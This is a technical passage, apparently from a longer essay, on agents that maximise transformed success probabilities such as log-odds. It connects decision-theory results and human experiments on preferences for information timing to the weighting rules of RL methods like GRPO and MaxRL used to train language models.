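This agent doesn't care when a one-stage gamble takes place, so a 60% chance of $100 is worth $36 whether it resolves in the first stage or the second. The agent in the earlier table does care, because it scores the project at 0.0086 when everything resolves early and at 0.0742 when everything resolves late. The two scores would agree at every p only if f were a straight line. Segal's method also requires a sure prize that is as good as an 80% chance of winning, which a project that can only succeed or fail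 doesn't have. An agent that averages a transformed success chance therefore uses f in the first stage and plain probability in the second, rather than the same rule in both.

### Early or late

*Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gives axioms for an agent that distinguishes between lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. In the two-period form in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution of Uncertainty* (Chew and Epstein, 1989), the agent takes the expected utility of whatever remains after the first period, applies an increasing function f to it, and averages the results. If success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0, the expected utility is the probability of success p, and the result is the average of f(p) over what the agent might know at the scoring date.

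The agent prefers early resolution if f is convex and late resolution if f is concave. The penalty for a signal, calculated earlier with KL divergences, is how much the agent's expected score falls when the signal arrives before the scoring date instead of after it.

Chew and Epstein measure such a preference by finding the odds at which a late coin toss is as good as a given early one. In the running example, a fair coin decides between the good and the bad state. If the coin is tossed before the scoring date, a log-odds agent values the project the same as a flat 0.32% chance of success. It would be just as happy with a late toss that gave only a 24% chance of the good state.

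People can reasonably prefer to learn an outcome earlier or later. Chew and Epstein describe a doctoral student whose exams have been graded and who is about to leave for a prepaid month's holiday in France. Some students would want the grade before they left and others would rather wait. In a variant, the student knows that one of two equally attractive universities has offered a job, but not which one. Indifference to timing seems more likely in that case. Maximizing a transform of the success chance also implies indifference to the timing of news that leaves p unchanged. Kubler and colleagues call the preference for early or late resolution in this model purely psychic and distinguish it from the practical value of knowing one's income in time to plan. A team launching a rocket has only the practical reason to care about timing.

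Chew and Epstein also prove that, over many periods, an agent with continuous preferences that keeps its plans and is indifferent to timing must maximize expected utility. This explains why, in the last section, transforming the chance at a single date let the agent keep its plans but made the date matter.

An agent can depart from expected utility and still welcome all information, but there is little room for such agents. *Intrinsic Preference for Information*, by Grant, Kajii and Polak, goes beyond Kreps and Porteus by dropping both the step-by-step evaluation and expected utility within each stage. It shows that liking information for its own sake is formally similar to liking risk, and that for smooth preferences it again reduces to a convexity condition. *Preference for Information* (Grant, Kajii and Polak, 1996) shows that an agent that always likes information and uses a smooth version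 of Quiggin's rule, or of the betweenness rules mentioned earlier, can differ from a Kreps–Porteus agent in at most one stage. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Non-expected Utility Models* (Grant, Kajii and Polak, 2000) reaches nearly the same conclusion from a preference for early resolution.

For a success chance, that leaves convex transforms. If f is convex, the best available score at each belief is the maximum of several convex functions, so it is also convex, and a free signal can't lower its average. But the agent will also give up some chance of success for news it can't use, as the log-odds agent did near 100%.

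### All at once or bit by bit

In *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, Dillenberger (2010) separates a dislike of gradual news from a preference for early or late news. For example, an anxious student may want an exam grade as soon as possible but would still rather wait for it than hear the mark for each question separately. Dillenberger keeps Segal's recursive agent, which is indifferent between early and late resolution, and defines a preference for one-shot resolution as never ranking a two-stage lottery above the single gamble with the same overall probabilities.

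Dillenberger proved that this preference is equivalent to an axiom about ordinary gambles, negative certainty independence. Under this axiom, if an agent prefers a gamble to a sure prize, mixing both with the same third gamble never reverses the ranking. Mixing can make the sure prize less attractive relative to the gamble, but not more. The axiom therefore permits the Allais pattern in which people prefer $3,000 to a chance of $4,000 only when the $3,000 is certain, and it forbids the opposite pattern. In one replication that Dillenberger cites, 119 of 236 people violated expected utility, only 16 of them in the forbidden direction.

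The recursive method links the two. It replaces each second-stage gamble with a sure sum and then mixes those sums. Under the axiom, a sure sum loses at least as much value from mixing as the gamble it replaces, so the two-stage value can't be higher than the one-stage value.

An agent of this type also ranks perfect information above every partial report. This property is stronger than the one Schlee studied, which compares perfect information only with no information. The agent may still prefer no report to a partial one.

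The gradual resolution premium is the amount the agent would pay to have everything settled in one stage. In the two-ticket example it is $36 − $28 = $8. The premium can grow very large when the news comes in many small steps. Suppose the agent wins $100 if most of an odd number of fair coin tosses land heads. The chance of winning is 50% at the start, however many tosses there are, but the agent hears the result of each toss separately and works backward with the rule w(p) = p². At every toss heads is at least as good as tails, so heads gets a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

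| Number of tosses | Value of the gamble | Gradual resolution premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.00 | – |
| 3 | $15.63 | $9.38 |
| 11 | $3.43 | $21.57 |
| 101 | Less than 1 cent | $25.00 |

For a broad class of such rules, Dillenberger shows how to split any gamble into enough stages to bring its value as close as one likes to that of its worst prize. He suggests this may help explain why people overpay for insurance on small items, such as a $90 phone that a retailer would insure for $1.70 a week.

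The rule in these examples prefers one-shot resolution only when there are two prizes. Suppose a fair coin decides between a certain $100 and a ticket with a 71% chance of $200. Squaring 71% gives about one half, so the ticket is also worth $100, and so is the coin toss. Combining the two stages into one gives a 35% chance of $200, a 50% chance of $100 and a 15% chance of nothing, which Quiggin's rule values at only $85. Someone who follows the rule would therefore pay to have the news in two steps. Dillenberger proves that no version of Quiggin's rule except expected utility always favors a single stage, and neither does any sufficiently smooth betweenness rule. The economist Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion is a betweenness rule that always favors a single stage. It counts prizes above a gamble's own certainty equivalent for less, and it isn't smooth because it has a kink at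 that point.

An agent that averages log-odds at a single scoring date doesn't accumulate premiums like those in the table. Its score depends only on its chance of success at noon on launch day, so eleven partial reports during the morning have the same effect on its average score as one report with the same contents at 11:59. If an agent objects more strongly to the eleven reports than to the single one, that is evidence that it rescales at every step.

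### Averaging over models of the world

So far a date has separated the uncertainties inside f from those outside it. The alternative is to separate them by kind. In the smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, the agent thinks that several probability distributions might be the right one. It calculates its expected utility under each, applies an increasing function, and averages the results using its own degree of belief in each distribution. With two outcomes this becomes

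score = Σₘ μₘ f(pₘ)

where μₘ is the agent's belief in model m and pₘ is the chance of success if m is right. This is reading B with models as the states.

An earlier version of the paper, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), gives the example of a manager who asks several experts for a venture's probability of success and gets several numbers. If one expert says 1%, another says 0.1%, and the manager trusts them equally, the venture is the same as the running project, which scores −5.75 under log-odds. A concave f makes the agent averse to ambiguity, meaning it dislikes disagreement among the models when their average stays the same. A linear f makes it neutral and restores reduction.

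A concave f means that the agent is more cautious about betting on which expert is right than about betting on an ordinary lottery at the same odds, perhaps because a 20% guess about experts feels less solid than a 20% lottery. Researchers dispute whether choices can separate this attitude from the agent's beliefs. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, used two thought experiments to argue that the model's foundations don't support the separation. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that the model handles both without difficulty.

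Learning which model is right does not in itself penalize this agent, because it already computes f separately for each model and averages the results. Such a report can therefore help the agent but never hurt it. An example is the earlier case with a backup plan that has a 0.2% chance of success in either state.

| Agent | Score without report | Average score with report | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
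| Takes log-odds of its overall chance at the scoring date | −5.20 | −5.40 | Refuses |
| Averages log-odds over models at all times | −5.75 | −5.40 | Accepts |

The two agents have the same beliefs, options and transform, and their scores all match after the report. They differ only in how they treat the uncertainty before the report.

A less reliable report on the models also doesn't lower the average score, provided it changes only the agent's beliefs about which model is right. News about events within a model still does. Suppose, as before, that the weather splits the good state's 1% chance into 1.9% and 0.1%, and is equally likely to be fair or foul whichever model is right. For an agent that lists the two models but not the weather, a forecast that is always right lowers the average score from −5.75 to −6.17. So this agent accepts a report from the engineers but declines one from the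 meteorologists. Li (2013), in *Preferences for Information and Ambiguity*, found a general result of this kind: an agent that keeps its plans dislikes partial information exactly when its preferences have a property closely related to ambiguity aversion.

### When the smooth model keeps its plans

News about the draw itself can also reverse a plan. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2024) shows this with an urn in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are blue and yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent considers every proportion equally likely and uses ln(1+x), where x is the expected payoff in dollars. The choice is between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is blue or yellow and one that pays $100 if it is red or yellow.

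| When the agent chooses | Blue or yellow | Red or yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| After hearing "not yellow" | 3.69 | 3.98 |

Both bets pay if the ball is yellow, so the choice between them matters only if it isn't. Yet the agent prefers blue in advance and red once it learns that the ball isn't yellow. An agent that foresees this switch would give up a little to avoid hearing the news. This calculation leaves the agent's beliefs about the proportions unchanged when yellow is ruled out. Updating them by Bayes' rule gives 3.84 and 3.89, which narrows the gap, but the preference still reverses.

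Savochkin and colleagues then ask when someone following the model can keep to their plans while ignoring what might have happened but didn't. Under some technical assumptions, they find only three such cases when f is concave and the report has two possible results.

1. Each model already implies what the report will be, so the report only rules models out.
2. All the models agree about everything that remains uncertain after the report.
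3. The transform is exponential, f(p) = −e^(−γp) up to scale, and the ranking of later options doesn't depend on how likely a model made the report.

Case 1 covers the engineers' report, which is why it caused no trouble. Log-probability and log-odds don't have the exponential form, so outside the first two cases they fail. (Without one of the technical assumptions, a logarithm can pass if the beliefs have a peculiar heavy-tailed shape. Savochkin and colleagues aren't sure that such examples matter in practice.)

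Switching to an exponential is an unattractive fix when success chances are small. To penalize the running project as much as log-odds do, γ would have to be about 285. The same agent would then treat a 50/50 gamble between a 10% and a 90% chance of success as equivalent to a chance of about 10.2%, because the exponential responds to absolute differences in p and the logarithm to relative ones.

Another repair changes how the stages fit together. *Recursive Smooth Ambiguity Preferences*, a 2009 paper by the model's three inventors, replaces each later stage by its equivalent and works backward, much as Segal did. This guarantees that plans hold, but it changes the objective. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the manager gets the venture on which the experts disagree or one with an agreed 0.5% chance. The original formula puts the coin inside each expert's model and values the whole prospect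 like a flat 0.47% chance. The recursive version first replaces the disputed venture by a flat 0.32%, then averages that with the agreed 0.5% to get 0.41%. If offered a flat 0.45% instead, an agent using the original formula would keep the coin toss, while one using the recursive version would take the offer.

*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) keeps the original formula but changes how the agent updates. After a report, the agent reweights its models so that the plan it preferred in advance still looks best. Savochkin and colleagues point out that the new weights then depend on that plan and on the options that were available, so two agents with the same prior beliefs and evidence can end up with different weights.

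### What belongs in the first stage

The choice of which uncertainties to average over can change the agent's plan as well as its score. Suppose a team can choose between two plans. Plan X has a 1% chance of success if the team's theory of the engine is right and 0.1% if it is wrong. Plan Y has a 0.9% chance in fair weather and 0.1% in foul. The theory has a 50% chance of being right and the weather has a 50% chance of being fair, so the overall chance of success is 0.55% for X and 0.50% for Y.

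| What the agent averages over outside f | X (mean log-odds) | Y (mean log-odds) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5.20 | −5.29 | X |
| The theory | −5.75 | −5.29 | Y |
| The weather | −5.20 | −5.80 | X |
| Both | −5.75 | −5.80 | X |

"Maximize expected log-odds" fits the last three rows equally well, and they don't all recommend the same plan.

The argument for the second row is that doubt about a theory differs from a known risk. Klibanoff and colleagues think that many people would act on this difference after reflection, though they grant that whether people should is debatable. For a team that only wants to succeed, the difference is a weak reason to choose Y, because Y brings five fewer successes in every 10,000 attempts. Doubt and physical chance are also hard to separate. If physical chance covers only what hasn't happened yet, a coin that has landed under a cup is no longer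 a matter of chance. If a coin toss decided between the good state and the bad one, the project's score would then fall from −5.20 to −5.75 when the coin landed, even though nobody had learned anything.

Physical chance can't all be averaged outside f, because that would include the result itself and leave only success probabilities of 0 and 1. Expected log-odds would then be undefined, and a finite transform would rank options by their overall probability of success, p. A transform changes choices only if some of the uncertainty is averaged outside it and some inside.

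Logical uncertainty is doubt about a mathematical fact, such as whether a long computation ends in an even number. Suppose the good state occurs if the number is even. An agent that leaves this doubt inside f expects to lose 0.55 nats by doing the calculation before the scoring date, so it has a reason to avoid the calculation. Moving the doubt outside f removes the penalty but can bring back the infinities. For example, if the project is to run a fixed program in search of a proof, whether it will succeed is itself a logical fact, so listing all logical facts as states leaves only chances of 0% and 100%.

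Doubt about one's own place arises when the agent knows what the world is like but not where it is in it. For example, two teams might be in identical rooms, one with equipment that gives a 1% chance of success and the other with equipment that gives 0.1%, and neither team knows which room it is in. If a team treats its room as a state, it averages the two log-odds. That is the same as adding log-odds over two separate projects, which is reading C. It would favor replacing both sets of equipment with ones that give 0.5%, even though the expected number of successes between the two teams would fall from 0.011 to 0.010.

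A designer can fix the boundary with a list of states, as in the smooth model, or with a scoring date, as in Kreps and Porteus. Either makes the objective complete, but they can assign different values to the same report, as the engineers' report showed. The designer can check a proposed boundary by moving one uncertainty at a time across it and seeing whether any choice changes. If a choice changes, the designer needs a reason for the boundary that justifies accepting the lower chance of success. Without such a reason, all the uncertainty belongs inside f, so that the agent maximizes p.

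## Recognising such an objective from behaviour

An observer usually sees an agent's choices but not its formula. The observer can learn about the transform from choices about news, but not from choices between projects with known, fixed chances of success. Three tests are to offer free news that changes no decision, to resolve the same gamble at once or in steps, and to compare the agent's advance plan with its later choice. Under reading A, an agent is indifferent to such news, doesn't care whether a gamble resolves at once or in steps, and keeps its plans, so any other response needs an explanation.

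### Free news at low and high chances

In the first test, the agent can no longer influence the result and chooses whether to learn it early. Its choices at a low and a high starting chance of success show how f curves.

| Transform | Full result, starting at 10% | Full result, starting at 90% | Preferred clue, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| ln p or pass@8 | Refuses | Refuses | Can prove success |
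| arcsin√p | Refuses | Accepts | Can prove success |
| −ln(1−p) | Accepts | Accepts | Can prove success |

The last column compares the same kind of mirror-image clues, one that can prove only success and one that can prove only failure. Log-odds become infinite once success or failure is certain, so testing a log-odds agent requires weaker clues. The agent then gives the same answer as the arcsin√p agent, provided neither clue moves its chance of success across 50%.

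A clue is positively skewed if it occasionally brings very good news and otherwise mildly bad news. Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond prove in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* that an agent choosing among clues that spread its chance of success equally widely prefers positive skew exactly when the slope of its transform is a convex function. Log-odds and every transform in the table except p meet this condition. Preferring positive skew is therefore evidence against maximizing p, but it does little to identify which transform the agent uses.

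The same researchers tested 700 people at the University of Michigan. Each participant had an even chance of winning $10, depending on a die that the experimenter rolled and hid under a cup. A computer that had the result offered them a choice between two sources of clues. Everyone then waited about half an hour for the announcement, and nothing they learned could change the prize. The table covers groups of 57 to 79 people who could choose between a clue and no clue.

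| Clue | Chance of winning after it | Share who took it | Average value (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full result | 0% or 100% | 70% | 7.6 |
| Can prove a win | 33% or 100% | 87% | 24.2 |
| Balanced | 21% or 79% | 81% | 16.3 |
| Can prove a loss | 0% or 67% | 72% | 11.3 |

The value is the payment people needed to give up the clue, with a minus sign for those who preferred no clue.

No single transform fits these numbers. An agent maximizing a concave transform would refuse all four clues. With a convex one, it would accept them all but value the full result most. With arcsin√p, it would refuse the clue that can prove a loss and be indifferent to the full result and the balanced clue.

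A mixture of types fits better. In a second experiment, 250 people made several choices each, and 78% wanted the full result early. Of these, 67% also chose a more informative balanced clue over a less informative, positively skewed one, as a convex transform predicts. Of those who refused the full result, only 44% chose a less informative balanced clue over a more informative, positively skewed one, whereas a concave transform predicts that all of them would. Most of those who refused seem to have been avoiding conclusive bad news rather than information in general.

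A third experiment, in the online appendix to *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, varied the chance of winning. Of the 35 people with a 10% chance, 63% wanted the full result early, compared with 89% of the 38 people with a 90% chance. Log-odds and arcsin√p both predict a rise, but they also predict that people with a 10% chance would refuse the early result, and most accepted it. If everyone had one of the three shapes in the first table, these shares would imply that about 63% of people were convex, 26% were concave and then convex, and 11% were concave. These estimates are rough because the groups were small, and 63% of 35 people isn't reliably different from half.

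The evidence on starting chances is mixed in other studies too. The appendix cites two that found people want early news more when a good outcome is more likely, and three that found mixed evidence or none. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2016), in *Random Evolving Lotteries and Intrinsic Preference for Information*, mention that investors check their portfolios more often after the market rises than after it falls, even when they don't trade. This would fit a transform that is convex at high chances, but recent good news might also affect how often they check, apart from any change in the chances.

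The preference for positive skew is better supported. Between 67% and 81% of people showed it in the first two experiments. Gauriot, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"*, reran the analysis on the original data and confirmed the preference with other statistical tests.

### One step or several

The second test keeps the overall chance fixed and changes how the gamble resolves. In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) asked 142 people to price bets on the color of a ball drawn from each of four urns. Each urn held ten balls, all either red or black. A correct bet paid 2 Canadian dollars to 104 of the participants and 20 dollars to the other 38.

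1. The even urn held five of each.
2. The unknown urn held a mixture that participants were told nothing about.
3. The uniform urn held anywhere from zero to ten red balls, with every number equally likely.
4. The all-or-nothing urn held ten red balls or ten black ones, with equal probability.

The even, uniform and all-or-nothing urns all give a 50% chance of winning, but only 23 of the 142 people priced them alike. The others fell mainly into two groups of similar size. One group priced the even urn highest and the all-or-nothing urn lowest, as if they applied a concave transform after learning what was in the urn. The other group priced those two urns about equally and the uniform urn lower, like Segal's recursive agent, who dislikes learning the outcome gradually but doesn't care whether they learn it early or late. Dillenberger puts this group at about 40% of the sample.

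However, Halevy's urns can't reveal a log-odds shape, because the possible chances in each urn are symmetric around 50%. An agent that averages arcsin√p therefore gives all three the same score. Some of the 23 people who seemed to multiply out the probabilities could have been using such a transform. To find out, an experimenter has to move the overall chance away from 50%.

*Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) did this with 94 students in France and a €50 prize. In one of its two-stage gambles, two balls go from a first urn into a second, and a draw from the second decides the bet. The table shows how many percentage points of success chance this should be worth to an agent that applies its transform between the stages, for a first urn of 12 balls of which 1, 6 or 11 win.

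| Transform | 1/12 chance | 1/2 chance | 11/12 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln p | −8.3 | −50 | −2.6 |
| arcsin√p | −6.6 | 0 | +6.6 |
| pass@2 | −1.9 | −10.3 | −12.1 |
| −ln(1−p) | +2.6 | +50 | +8.3 |

The students priced this gamble €0.66 below the matching simple one at a 1/12 chance, €1.93 below at 1/2 and €3.02 below at 11/12. Their dislike of it grew with the chance of winning. A log-odds shape predicts the opposite, and only pass@2 predicts the direction correctly.

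Another gamble in the study, which settled everything in the first stage, also rules out pass@2. A pass@2 agent should dislike this gamble about twice as much as the gradual version, but the students disliked it less. Their discounts were €0.06, €0.48 and €1.45, and their average discount wasn't reliably different from zero.

The recursive method predicts the discounts better. With the earlier rule w(p) = p² and utility in euros, it gives discounts of €0, €3.10 and €3.47 for the gradual gamble and none for the early one. But that rule values a simple 1/12 chance of €50 at €0.35, whereas the students valued it at €9.91, so it is at best right about the pattern of discounts. That pattern was clear only among students who priced the two-stage gambles before the simple ones.

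Experiments that deliver news in installments have had less consistent results. Zimmermann (2015), in *Clumped or Piecewise?*, let people choose between hearing about a lottery all at once or in pieces, and found little support for a systematic aversion to piecemeal news. Nielsen, in *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, found no evidence of an aversion to gradual resolution. Dillenberger, however, cites an experiment in which everyone had to commit to the same investment for three periods. People who expected a report after every period invested significantly less than those who expected only the final total.

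The investment result suggests either rescaling at every step, rather than at a single scoring date, or a dislike of seeing losses. Because investments can have many outcomes, the experiment doesn't isolate a transform of a single probability of success.

### Plans made in advance and choices made later

The third test is for agents that fit reading C, meaning they weigh f(p) against costs. In the running project, suppose the agent can pay to raise its chance of success in the bad state from 0.1% to 0.2%. Before a report on the state, the observer asks for the highest price the agent would commit to paying if the state is bad. The observer asks again after a bad report. An agent that puts a fixed value on success gives the same price both times.

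In a second version of the test, success is nearly certain, with a chance of 99.9% in the good state and 99% in the bad one. The payment raises the chance in the bad state to 99.1%. The table gives the later price as a multiple of the earlier one.

| Objective | Low chances | High chances |
|---|---|---|
| p minus cost | 1 | 1 |
| ln p minus cost | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Log-odds minus cost | 4.0 | 0.56 |
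| arcsin√p minus cost | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| −ln(1−p) minus cost | 1.0 | 0.55 |

It takes both versions to distinguish most of these objectives. After bad news, a log-odds agent pays four times its planned price when success is unlikely and about half its planned price when success is nearly certain.

Equal prices before and after the report don't prove that an agent maximizes p. An agent on reading B with a single scoring date after the report also gives equal prices, and only its attitude to useless news distinguishes it from an agent that maximizes p. A resolute agent might repeat its earlier price. With people, the observer can avoid such repetition by asking one group only before the report and a similar group only after it.

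Human reversals are harder to interpret than they appear in the table. When people depart from their plans, as Etchart-Vincent reports, the cause may be impatience or a change of mood. A control group that waits equally long but receives a report with no news would show how much of the change the news caused.

### Other reasons for the same choices

**Dread** can make people refuse news even if they don't value their chance of success for its own sake. Masatlioglu and colleagues asked 626 adults aged 40 or over about an imaginary saliva test for genes that affect Alzheimer's risk. When the test covered both protective and risky variants, 28% declined it. Of those who declined, 19% would have taken a test for the protective variant alone, but only 4% would have taken one for the risky variant alone.

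Masatlioglu and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey of testing for Huntington's disease as an example of people avoiding medical news they could use. Someone with one affected parent usually has a 50% chance of having inherited the disease. A conclusive test would leave the average of arcsin√p unchanged and send the average of ln p to minus infinity. Refusing the test therefore fits a concave transform better than a log-odds shape, but dread would explain the refusal just as well.

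Varying the length of the wait could separate the two explanations. Dread should matter more if someone has to live with bad news for a month than for a minute, whereas a transform applied at a fixed date gives the same answer in both cases. Masatlioglu and colleagues knew of no study that had varied the wait directly. They note that the gambles used by Halevy and by Abdellaoui and colleagues had no delay between the stages, so dread is unlikely to explain those results.

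In *Attention and Dread*, Falk and Zimmermann found that most people wanted news sooner, but later news became more attractive when people could turn their attention away from an unpleasant event. Participants' starting chances seemed to make no difference. A transform of p depends only on the chances, so an experimenter can test for attention by giving one group an absorbing task during the wait and leaving the other idle.

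People may also feel a fall in their chances more strongly than an equal rise. This **loss aversion over news** puts the bend in the value function at whatever chance the person started with, while the bend in log-odds stays at 50%. Offering small, balanced news at a 90% chance can distinguish the two, because a log-odds agent accepts it and a loss-averse person refuses it.

Loss aversion and a concave transform both predict refusal at 90%, so the experimenter needs another test to distinguish them. Halving the size of the news cuts the penalty to about a quarter under a smooth transform, but only to half for a loss-averse person. One well-known model of loss aversion, by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, predicts that a person with a 50% chance of success will be indifferent between mirror-image clues. The Michigan experiments contradict that model.

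Some people refuse news because they don't trust themselves to stick to their plan after hearing it. An experimenter can test for this by offering the news twice, once with the later choice open and once with it locked in advance. If the person refuses only when the choice is open, they wanted commitment. An agent that maximizes its average log-odds of success would still refuse with the choice locked if its probabilities of success were below 50%.

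**Habit** could explain some of Halevy's prices. If a subject drew twice from each urn, replacing the ball after the first draw, the chance of at least one win would be 75% with the even urn, 65% with the uniform urn and 50% with the all-or-nothing urn. Someone used to repeated bets like this, where it makes sense to prefer the even urn, could carry that preference over to a single draw. Their prices would look like those of a pass@2 agent, because pass@2 is the actual chance of winning at least once in two draws. An experimenter can check for this by changing how many draws count.

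Finally, some people may **miscalculate**. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policymakers, found that most of them multiplied out known probabilities when these were simple enough. Printing the overall chance beside each gamble would test this explanation, since the price gap should close if miscalculation caused it.

People's preferences about when to learn an outcome depend on how the choice is described, which a function of p alone cannot explain. Nielsen found that people preferred to delay the resolution of a two-stage lottery but wanted the result sooner when the same uncertainty was presented as a choice of information. They were willing to pay to avoid news in the first case and to get it in the second. *Timing and Skewness of Information Revelation*, by Diecidue and colleagues, rules out one explanation, that people care whether the outcome is already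 settled when they choose. It also finds that preferences about skew differ between the two descriptions. An observer should therefore try both descriptions before inferring a transform of p.

### Running the tests on a language model

An observer can put each question to a fresh copy of a language model that has no memory of the other questions. One copy can give its price before the report and another its price after a bad report, so neither has an earlier answer to repeat. The observer should ask each question many times, in both the lottery wording and the information wording, and include the overall probabilities so that an arithmetic mistake doesn't look like a preference.

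Answers about imaginary gambles may not match what a model does in its own work. A more direct test would let the model submit a solution to a programming task, then offer it a tool that estimates whether the solution is correct. Using the tool would carry no penalty, and the model could not revise its solution afterwards. Because a model might call the tool out of habit, the test should compare its use on tasks the model usually fails and tasks it usually passes, instead of relying on the overall rate. A log-odds agent would avoid the tool on the hard tasks and seek it on the easy ones, while a habit of calling tools should appear on both.

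## Choosing a transform when training language models on right-or-wrong tasks

A developer can derive a training method's transform from the code that weights the model's answers, instead of inferring it from behavior with the tests in the last section.

Developers train language models on math and programming problems roughly as follows.

1. Take a prompt from a collection and sample several answers from the model.
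2. Run a program, called a verifier, that marks each answer right or wrong.
3. Give each answer a weight, then adjust the model's parameters so that answers with positive weights become more likely and answers with negative weights less likely.

The methods that Davis and Recht analyze all increase the average of f(p) over prompts, and the weights in the third step determine f.

### How the weights determine the transform

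Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a prompt. For each sampled answer, training moves the parameters by the answer's weight times ∇ln π(y). The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of change that raises a quantity fastest. The oldest method, REINFORCE, gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0. Its average update, with the sums running over right answers, is

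Σ π(y) ∇ln π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇p

because ∇ln π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y). So REINFORCE increases p itself.

By the chain rule, ∇f(p) = f′(p)∇p, so multiplying a prompt's update by f′(p) changes the objective from p to f(p). The other methods do this with an estimate of p. Rejection sampling averages over only the right answers, which divides REINFORCE's update by the fraction of answers that are right. That fraction is about p, and 1/p is the slope of ln p, so the objective is approximately ln p.

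GRPO gives each answer a score of 1 or 0, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction reduces noise without changing the direction of the average update, because ∇ln π(y) averages to zero over all the model's answers. If p is the model's probability of answering correctly, the standard deviation is about √(p(1−p)), so dividing by it multiplies the update by about 1/√(p(1−p)), the slope of 2 arcsin√p. Dividing by the variance instead would make the factor about 1/(p(1−p)), the slope of log-odds.

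Suppose 2 of 16 answers are right. After subtracting the average, a right answer has a weight of 0.875 and a wrong one −0.125. GRPO turns these into 2.65 and −0.38. Dividing the original weights by the variance instead gives 8 and −1.14. The gaps between the right and wrong weights are 1, 3.02 and 9.14, which are the slopes of the three transforms at the observed pass rate of 12.5%.

The match with f is approximate because the method sees a few answers and not p itself. Davis and Recht also give the exact transform for M answers per prompt. Let g(s) be the gap between the right and wrong weights when s of the other M−1 answers are right. Then

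f′(p) = Σₛ g(s) × (probability that s of the other M−1 answers are right)

This slope is finite even at p = 0, where ln p and log-odds are infinitely steep. A developer who wants a particular smooth f can use the formula in reverse and set g(s) to f′(s/(M−1)).

The table gives the slopes in the limit of many answers per prompt.

| Method | Transform | Slope at 1% | Slope at 50% | Slope at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
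| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin√p | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Rejection sampling | ln p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO, dividing by the variance | Log-odds | 101 | 4 | 101 |

A prompt's influence depends on ∇p as well as the slope, and ∇p shrinks near pass rates of 0% and 100%. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) accounts for this by multiplying the slope by p(1−p). At pass rates of 1%, 50% and 99%, REINFORCE then has weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, so it learns mostly from prompts of medium difficulty. With ln p the weights are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, which favors hard prompts, and with log-odds the weight is 1 at every pass rate.

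Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that a model that exactly imitates its own successes, as rejection sampling aims to make it do, never lowers its chance of success, although the gain can be tiny. Suppose a model picks equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The two actions appear almost equally often among its successes, so imitating those successes raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

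### Log-probability as a sum of pass@k terms

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method, MaxRL, that approaches ln p as the number of sampled answers grows. It starts from the series used earlier to relate the two charges for information:

ln p = −[(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …]

Each (1−p)^k is 1 − pass@k, so taking gradients gives

∇ln p = ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …

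REINFORCE keeps only the first term, and MaxRL keeps the first T. The k-th term, pass@k divided by k, has slope (1−p)^(k−1) with respect to p, so the slopes of the first T terms form a geometric series that sums to (1−(1−p)^T)/p.

A developer doesn't have to estimate the terms separately. If K of N answers are right, REINFORCE adds up ∇ln π over the right answers and divides by N. MaxRL divides the same sum by K, and does nothing if K is zero. The probability of at least one right answer is 1−(1−p)^N, and in that case the average of ∇ln π over the right answers has an expected value of ∇p/p. Multiplying this probability by this expected value gives exactly the slope above, with T = N.

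Sampling more answers therefore changes the objective as well as reducing noise. At a pass rate of 1%, the slope is 14.9 with 16 answers and 72 with 128, compared with 100 for ln p. Davis and Recht had derived the same finite transform for rejection sampling with a fixed number of answers.

In practice MaxRL also subtracts the average score, so each answer's weight is its score minus the average, divided by the average. With 2 right answers out of 16, each right answer gets a weight of 7 and each wrong one gets −1. MaxRL differs from GRPO in only one line of code, which divides by the average score instead of the standard deviation. Skipping prompts with no right answers then makes T equal to N−1.

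### What happened when models trained on it

The MaxRL experiments compare MaxRL with GRPO and RLOO. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that subtracts the average score of the other answers and still increases p.

| Task | Model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 | REINFORCE and exact training on ln p | With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed exact training, while REINFORCE hardly improved |
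| Solving 17×17 mazes, with a million for training | Transformer with 3 million parameters | RLOO, GRPO | MaxRL with 4 answers per maze beat RLOO with 128, and with 16 it beat GRPO with 128 |
| GSM8K school math, up to 50 passes through the data | SmolLM2-360M-Instruct | RLOO, GRPO | MaxRL learned more slowly at first but overtook both after about 30 passes |
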